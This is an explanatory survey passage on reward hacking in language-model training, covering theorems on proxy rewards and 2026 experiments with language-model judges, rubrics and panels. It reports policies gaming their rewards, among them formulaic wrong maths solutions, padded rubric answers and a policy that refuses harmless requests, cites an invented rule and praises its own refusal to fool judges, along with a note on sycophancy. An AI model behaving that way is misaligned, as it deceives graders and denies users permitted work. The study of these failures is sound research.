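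The theorem fits a reward model that ignores a quality, such as the factuality reward in the T5 experiments, which ignored informative detail. It fits a general reward model less well, because one that reads the whole output can respond to anything visible in it. But some qualities aren't visible in the output. For example, if a coding assistant claims to have run a test, a reward model given only the reply can't detect whether the assistant did.

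Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a broader claim. They argue that every optimized AI agent will neglect the qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover, whatever the training method. In their model, quality has N dimensions, the evaluation covers only K of them, and the agent divides a fixed budget of effort among all N. Let wᵢ be the weight that the developer gives to quality i, and rᵢ the weight it has in the evaluation. The agent's own weight is

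λ·rᵢ + (1 − λ)·wᵢ for a covered quality, and

(1 − λ)·wᵢ for an uncovered one.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the evaluation drives the agent, as opposed to the developer's goals that the agent has absorbed. This λ is unrelated to the λ in the variance penalty.

In a simple example, two qualities are equally important (w = 1 for both), and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The covered quality has r = 1, and λ = 0.5. Splitting the effort evenly is ideal and gives a total quality of 1.41. The agent's weights are 1 for the covered quality and 0.5 for the other, so it spends 80% of its effort on the covered one and reaches a total of 1.34, a loss of about 5%.

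The strongest assumption is that the evaluation gives some qualities no weight. Wang and Huang consider this undeniable, because a finite signal can't fully describe a quality with more dimensions. They anticipate the objection that one reward model could judge the whole output, and reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. But a single score would lead the agent to the ideal division of effort if it equalled the developer's own weighted sum of all N qualities. The distortion in their model comes from the zero weights, and whether a given reward model has any is a question for experiments.

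The theorem also measures the loss against the best possible policy, not the starting one. Suppose the policy in the example had started with 5% of its effort on the covered quality and 95% on the other, for a total of 1.20. Training would raise the total to 1.34, but the result would still be distorted by the theorem's definition. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that true reward will peak and then decline.

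One of the paper's corollaries is wrong as stated. It defines a distortion index, the agent's weight on a quality divided by the developer's, and states that the agent spends too little effort on a covered quality whose index is below 1. But if the evaluation weight in the example falls from 1 to 0.8, the covered quality has an index of 0.9 and the agent spends 76% of its effort there instead of the ideal 50%. This happens because the uncovered quality has an even lower index, 0.5, so the agent shifts effort from it to the covered one. The main theorem doesn't depend on this corollary.

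Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows when agents use tools, because each pair of tools can interact and create a new quality to check. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities and 100 tools at least 5,050. Evaluation would cover a shrinking share of these qualities unless the resources for it grew with the square of the number of tools. This assumes every additional quality takes at least a fixed amount of resources to evaluate. A reward model that could judge unfamiliar combinations correctly would avoid much of that work, so the argument again depends on how well reward models generalize.

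### Small average errors and rare large ones

A reward model can be accurate on average and still lead an optimizer to a bad policy. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward model scores every answer correctly except one worthless answer, which it scores 1 instead of 0. If the starting policy writes that answer once in 10,000 times, the mean squared error on its answers is only 0.0001. A policy that always writes that answer scores 1 under the reward model but has a true reward of 0.

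Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a general limit. They measure how far a policy π has moved from the starting policy by its coverage coefficient,

C = average, over outputs of π, of (probability under π) / (probability under the starting policy).

A policy that always writes one answer with a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 has C = 10,000. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's outputs. For any method of choosing an answer and any achievable C of at least 16, Huang and colleagues prove that there are cases in which the chosen answer falls short of what a policy with coverage at most C would achieve by at least

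¼ · √(C · ε²).

With C = 10,000 and ε² = 0.0001, the worst-case shortfall is at least 0.25. No selection rule can avoid this in every case, because the scores alone aren't enough to identify which rare answers the reward model has scored wrongly. A particular reward model may do much better.

The proof in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed errors can defeat a KL penalty relies on a policy that behaves like the starting policy except that, with probability 1/t, it writes an output that the reward model overrates by more than t. This raises the average score by about 1 or more, however large t is. If q is the probability that the starting policy writes such an output, the KL divergence is roughly

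(1/t) · log((1/t)/q).

The table compares a heavy tail, where q = 1/t³, with a light one, where q = e^(−t).

| t | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the light tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence in nats shrinks towards zero while the gain in score remains. True reward hardly changes, since at t = 10,000 the policy behaves differently in only one in 10,000 outputs. Only finitely many texts fit into a context window, so their scores have a maximum and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. The paper treats errors as effectively heavy-tailed if they follow such a distribution up to large enough values.

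Its experiments suggest that the scores of actual reward models have light-tailed distributions. The reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but the distribution of its scores for random strings of tokens was harder to classify.

The more hopeful result for light-tailed errors also assumes that the errors are independent of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that they were not independent in the gold-model experiments, where true reward eventually fell. It gives an example in which selection fails even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. Outputs with a quality between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the reward model scores all other outputs exactly. About one in 500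 of these mediocre outputs scores above 6, but only about one output in a billion has a quality above 6. Selecting for very high scores therefore yields almost only mediocre outputs.

### Keeping the policy where the scores are right

These theorems don't prove that a reward model's scores on unlabelled answers are wrong. A reward model with a good pretrained network may have learned enough about language and facts to judge answers quite unlike those in its preference data. Fitted overoptimization falls as reward models get larger, which is evidence that larger models extrapolate better. Developers can also train a model's behaviour on inputs far from its data. For images, whose pixel values have a bounded range, Hein and colleagues found a training method that lowers confidence on distant inputs without increasing errors on the original task.

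The optimizer may also be unable to reach some errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* used a gradient-guided search to find token sequences that the Starling reward model overrates. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama chat model's texts, but the Llama model would write it with a probability of only about e^(−1340). A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model and raise its average score by only about 0.02. With the same divergence, it could gain far more by favouring ordinary texts that score highly. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so there may be worse errors that are easier to reach.

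How much protection a limited search gives depends on where the valid region ends. In the length example, suppose the starting policy's answers average 150 words, with a normal spread and a standard deviation of 50. All five reward models prefer longer answers, so best-of-n picks the longest. The best of 4 averages about 200 words, which is ideal. The best of 1,000 averages about 310 words, and the best of 60,000 about 360, which is too long but nowhere near 5,000. Under a KL budget of K nats, the average length can't exceed

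150 + 50·√(2K).

This gives 200 words at 0.5 nats, 400 at 12.5 and 1,150 at 200. A long reinforcement learning run can exceed 200 nats, as the WARM experiments did.

The coverage coefficient gives a more general guarantee. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a policy's proxy reward can't overstate its true reward by more than √C · ε on average. For best-of-n, the percentile density n·u^(n−1) gives C = n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, so the overstatement is at most about

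ε · √(n/2).

If ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.02 for 10 samples and 0.22 for 1,000. For 60,000 samples it is 1.7, which guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Halving ε allows four times as many samples with the same guarantee. A larger reward model or an ensemble can therefore help a lot if it reduces ε, although shared errors limit how far an ensemble can reduce it.

The guarantee is useful for large numbers of samples only if ε is very small, and developers would have to measure ε with true judgements. A check of 100,000 outputs that found no errors would limit ε² to about 0.00003, which keeps the overstatement below 0.1 for up to about 670 samples. Existing reward models would not pass that check, since even the largest T5 reward models misranked more than a quarter of held-out summary pairs. With ε = 0.1, the bound on the overstatement exceeds 0.1 at just two samples. Best-of-n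 often works well far beyond that point, so the guarantee is too pessimistic to predict where true reward will start to fall. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their own bounds, which use the same measure of error, may be conservative.

They also propose an alternative to best-of-n, called InferenceTimePessimism, which penalizes the coverage coefficient instead of the KL divergence. Suppose that the aim is to maximize

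average reward − (β/2) · (C − 1).

At the optimum, an output with score r has its starting probability multiplied by (r − c)/β, or by zero if r is below c, where c is a constant that makes the new probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.1, overrating a rare output by 0.5 therefore adds at most 5 to this multiplier. Under a KL penalty with the same β, the same error would multiply the output's probability by about 148.

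InferenceTimePessimism approximates such a policy by drawing samples and accepting or rejecting them, without any further training. Because β fixes the target policy, extra samples only improve the approximation. Huang and colleagues prove that the method's performance doesn't deteriorate as the number of samples grows, whereas best-of-n's can. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell with more samples, while the new method's did not fall. A developer still has to choose β, and a suitable value depends on the size of the reward model's errors.

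Another way to stay within the valid region is to update the proxy as the policy changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most and the agent wastes no resources, there is a neighbourhood around the current state in which every gain in proxy reward is a real gain. A person who revises the proxy each time before the agent leaves that neighbourhood gets steady improvement. Collecting new comparisons on the latest policy's outputs and retraining the reward model follows the same logic, provided that the new labels capture what has started to go wrong.

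Because training data is finite, neither the size of a reward model nor the number of models in an ensemble can alone guarantee protection against reward hacking. A reward model with a trillion parameters, or an ensemble of a thousand models, could still overrate some output that nobody has checked, and strong enough optimization might find it. Both defences can still be useful, because a policy only has to stay among outputs that the reward model ranks accurately. Developers can find out whether it does by limiting the optimization and having people check the new policy's outputs.

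## Language-model judges and panels as the reward

In many recent experiments, the reward comes from a language model that reads an answer and outputs a verdict. The verdict may be a score from 0 to 9, a choice between two answers, or a "Yes" to a question such as "Is the answer correct?" Such a judge can follow written grading instructions and reason before it decides. According to *Think-RM* (2025), judges that write out their reasoning are a more robust alternative to conventional reward models.

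Both defences also apply to language-model judges, since a developer can choose a stronger judge or average the scores of a panel. In experiments from 2026, stronger judges reduced reward hacking and a panel made training smoother, but neither prevented reward hacking.

### Four judges and school mathematics

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A language-model judge read the problem, the Qwen model's solution and its final answer, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to "Yes", so training needed no answer key.

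At first the policy judged its own solutions. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as when the reward came from the correct answers. When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer many times, or included claims that no other conclusion was logical.

In one problem, a customer has ordered two burgers at $3.20, two portions of fries at $1.90 and two milkshakes at $2.40, and needs to spend $18 to get free delivery. The order comes to $15, so the customer needs to spend $3 more. The policy output the answer 12 before doing any arithmetic, gave the order's total as $18, and then wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12.

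Rentschler and Roberts then added three judges with fixed weights, from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, and averaged the four log-probabilities. The reward curve was noticeably smoother than with one judge. But accuracy again collapsed late in training while the panel's reward kept rising, because the policy had found solution templates that got high scores from most of the judges.

Averaging logarithms penalises a single low score more than averaging probabilities does. Suppose three judges give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%. The average probability is about 75%, but the average logarithm corresponds to only 31%, so the solution scores lower than one to which all four judges give 50%. A log-probability also can't exceed zero, so one judge can't raise the average with an enormous score, as a member of the ensemble did in the kettle example. This panel's scoring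 was therefore somewhat conservative, like the minimum rule. The panel still failed, which suggests that the judges shared most of the errors the policy exploited, much as Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

Better judges might have kept working for longer. One of the four judges was the policy itself, and using SmolLM as the only judge had already lowered accuracy.

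Giving the judge a few correct answers helped more than adding judges. Rentschler and Roberts returned to self-judging and included the correct answer in the judge's prompt for some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of the problems and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%.

The logarithm in the reward may explain why so few correct answers are enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a formulaic wrong solution raises the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99%, which increases the reward by about 0.1. If the judge can see the correct answer, the same solution might lower the probability to 0.01%, which reduces the reward by about 9. With one such problem in every hundred, the gains and losses roughly cancel. This remedy works only for tasks where some correct answers exist.

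### A weak and a strong judge with the same rubric

Open-ended questions about medicine or science rarely have a single correct answer, so developers often give the judge a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the combined weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and an answer meets the first and the last, the reward is 0.7.

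Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on such rewards, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics but was not used in training. The table compares several candidate judges with the panel's majority on answers from the untrained policy.

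| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Criteria wrongly accepted, medicine | Criteria wrongly accepted, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% |

A judge's accuracy depends on more than its size. The 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model was nearly as accurate as the version six times its size, while a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model was far less accurate than either.

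Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted since the last check and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The weak judge's reward climbed throughout, but the panel's reward in medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by the middle of training and then fell to 0.36. With the strong judge, the share of newly accepted criteria that the whole panel rejected stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

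Some of the remaining rejections under the strong judge may be the panel's errors rather than the judge's. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, and GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the individual panel members did. However, requiring all three panel members to reject a criterion makes panel errors less likely.

A similar split appeared on HealthBench, an outside benchmark that grades answers to medical questions with rubrics written by physicians. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. (By these figures it lost about a fifth of its gain, though the paper reports a quarter.) With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

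Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake. One of their rubrics requires an answer to say that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. Judges made three main types of mistake, which this criterion can illustrate:

- They accepted part of a compound requirement, such as the increase in plasma without the comparison with red cells (36% of cases).
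- They credited something that an answer only implied, such as the dilution (35%).
- They accepted a related statement in place of the exact one, such as a general remark about blood changes in pregnancy (29%).

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The stronger judge therefore made fewer errors but still made every type. A panel of the two might still help, because judges with the same weaknesses could fail on different answers. But the result suggests that a policy can learn habits that both would wrongly reward, such as covering a topic broadly without making the exact claim.

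### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Three frontier models are too expensive for many developers to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a signal that needs only the policy. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, sampled ten answers per prompt, and calculated how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric and without it. The self-internalization gap is

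(average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (average log-probability per token with the rubric).

If the two averages are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write after reading it.

In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's own reward always peaked at or near the end, so it gave no sign of when to stop training. In the weak-judge runs, the gap stopped closing midway through training, then levelled off or widened. This is probably because a policy exploiting a judge's mistakes writes answers that it wouldn't write if simply asked to satisfy the rubric.

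The comparison is useful only if the answers written with the rubric stay good throughout training. They did in medicine, where the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83, while the policy's ordinary answers never reached 0.38. But the signal measures how closely the policy follows the rubric, so a developer can't use it to detect faults in the rubric itself.

### Rewards that a perfect judge would also give

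The rubric was at fault even in the runs with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of three models to compare the final medical policy with the model it started from. The panel preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

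| Quality | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain much of this pattern. About 90% of their weight was on presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format. Less than 9% was on absence criteria, which penalize errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and a longer answer is more likely to include what the rubric lists but also more likely to contain errors.

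This is the omitted-attribute problem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. The rubrics mostly ignored excess detail, so the answers grew longer, whereas in the factuality task of the T5 experiments they got shorter. As in that task, a larger judge or panel would not have corrected the problem.

Stronger judges limited the damage. In GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one.

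Judges grading without a rubric had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors, and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer with none, which may have favoured the starting model over the trained policies. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, but it fell while the HealthBench score rose, so even a rubric written by physicians missed some of what the panel penalised. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy only once, and no human graders compared the final answers.

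### Larger policies

A larger policy might exploit a judge's errors sooner, or it might rely on them less. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge for policies of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned higher rewards from the panel, but the share of rejected credits began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes. This agrees with the 2022 finding that policy size had little effect on overoptimization. The stopping signal also worked at each size, peaking at the same step as the panel's reward for the two smaller policies and 75 steps earlier for the largest.

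Size made more difference in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The policies, which were models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters that read images and text, had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward followed simple rules and strongly favoured refusals. A second also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A model with 235 billion parameters judged the results.

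| Policy | Reward | Outputs judged to be reward hacking | Average change in quality (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Favours refusals | 42.6% | −0.98 |
| 32 billion | Favours refusals | 18.3% | −0.64 |
| 2 billion | Also checks the answer | 25.5% | +0.21 |
| 32 billion | Also checks the answer | 11.9% | +0.22 |

Larger policies exploited the first reward less often, but even the largest got worse on average. With the second reward, policies of every size improved on average. Changing the reward therefore helped more than making the policy sixteen times as large.

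Adding checks did not always reduce hacking. After Yao and colleagues added a keyword test for whether an answer described the image, the smallest policy's hacking rate rose from 25.5% to 27.7%. In a separate experiment with charts, a language-model judge that checked for this by meaning rather than by keyword reduced hacking.

These rewards mostly came from fixed rules, which may be why the results differ from those with rubrics. A policy that answers well from the start has less reward to gain by refusing everything, but it can still gain reward by giving vague answers if the judge accepts them.

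### Judges that reason before they decide

Having a judge reason is another way to strengthen the reward without adding parameters, because it uses more computation for each verdict. Judges that reason do better in static tests, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether training with them produces better policies.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared the two kinds of judge on creative writing. They first trained a gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, on pairs of Reddit stories in which the story with more votes counted as better. The gold judge agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. It then labelled about 22,000 pairs for training smaller judges of 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Some of these smaller judges gave only an answer, while others reasoned first.

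At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on held-out stories. Each judge then trained policies of up to 8 billion parameters. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge chose one, and online DPO made the policy more likely to write stories like the chosen one.

Raychev and colleagues compared answer-only judges with reasoning judges in eight matched comparisons, and in seven of them the answer-only judge produced the better policy according to the gold judge. They measured this with Elo ratings, where a higher rating means a policy wins more often. When the judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy's rating peaked at 961 with the answer-only judge and at 803 with the reasoning judge.

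The policy trained with the reasoning judge then fell to a rating of 501 by step 460, compared with 542 for a policy trained with the original Qwen model as its reasoning judge. The original model produced the better policy by the end, even though it agreed with the gold judge on only 60.0% of story pairs and the trained judge agreed on 83.2%. Partly trained reasoning judges could also produce better policies than fully trained ones.

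The survey by Wang and colleagues also describes this "evaluator-rewarder gap". Accuracy still has value. In the same experiments, larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy, although the trend was less regular for judges that reasoned.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the answer-only judges learned from labelled examples while the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning. A smaller follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive overall.

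Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale found what looks like the opposite result in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge for general requests, trained Qwen judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, and used the Qwen judges to train three policies with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters.

Every policy trained with an answer-only judge of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters eventually showed severe reward hacking. Most earned close to the maximum of 9 from the training judge while the gold judge's score fell. Larger judges generally delayed the fall in the gold score and raised its peak, as in the 2022 experiments. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent the fall.

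With reasoning judges of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the score rose because the policies had learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented rule against them, and add an assessment that praised the refusal. The 8-billion-parameter Llama policy did this in each of more than 100 outputs they inspected.

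The trick worked on judges that were not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against such outputs, but the judge still failed to detect them.

Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers could not have predicted these outcomes. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

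| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score in long training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, answer only | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14 billion, answer only, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 8 billion, reasoning, without the gold judge's reasoning as examples | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| 8 billion, reasoning, with those examples | 89.3 | Keeps rising through deceptive outputs |

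The second and fourth judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally well but led to opposite results. The fourth had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning step by step and probably copied its weaknesses too, so a policy trained against it would find tricks that also work on the gold judge. Judges that wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning before deciding led to higher gold scores than those that wrote about 43 or 200.

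In both experiments, the kind of judge most like the gold judge did better. Answer-only judges did better on the stories, where the gold judge answered without reasoning, while judges trained on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning did better when that model was the gold judge. Gao and colleagues had warned that errors shared with the gold model would make a proxy look better than it is, and Liu and colleagues show this happening in a way that anyone reading the outputs would notice.

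*CE-RM* (2026) also reports a gap between judges' benchmark scores and their value in reinforcement learning. It attributes the gap partly to training judges to compare two answers, and proposes a 4-billion-parameter judge that scores one answer at a time. The format alone can't be the cause, since Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with both scores and comparisons. A Llama policy trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers learned its own tricks, including making up requirements that only its answer met. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on Arena Hard's difficult prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both.

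### What developers do in practice

Cost limits how strong a training judge can be. Liu and colleagues ran each policy on 32 GPUs and its reasoning judge on another 32, and a run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours. Comparing answers in pairs took roughly six times as long as scoring them one at a time. Mahmoud and colleagues name cost as one reason weak judges remain common.

Developers can avoid a learned judge when a rule can check the answer. In the large-scale reasoning training behind DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward correct final answers and the required format. It explained in its January 2025 report that neural reward models may suffer from reward hacking in training at that scale, and that retraining them takes extra resources and complicates the process. It still used reward models for general requests, which such rules can't grade.

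OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows a risk of combining rewards. According to OpenAI, the main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy until the update's changes, including a reward based on users' ratings, together weakened that signal. A combined reward is easier to exploit than the original if the added reward favours behaviour that the original discourages.
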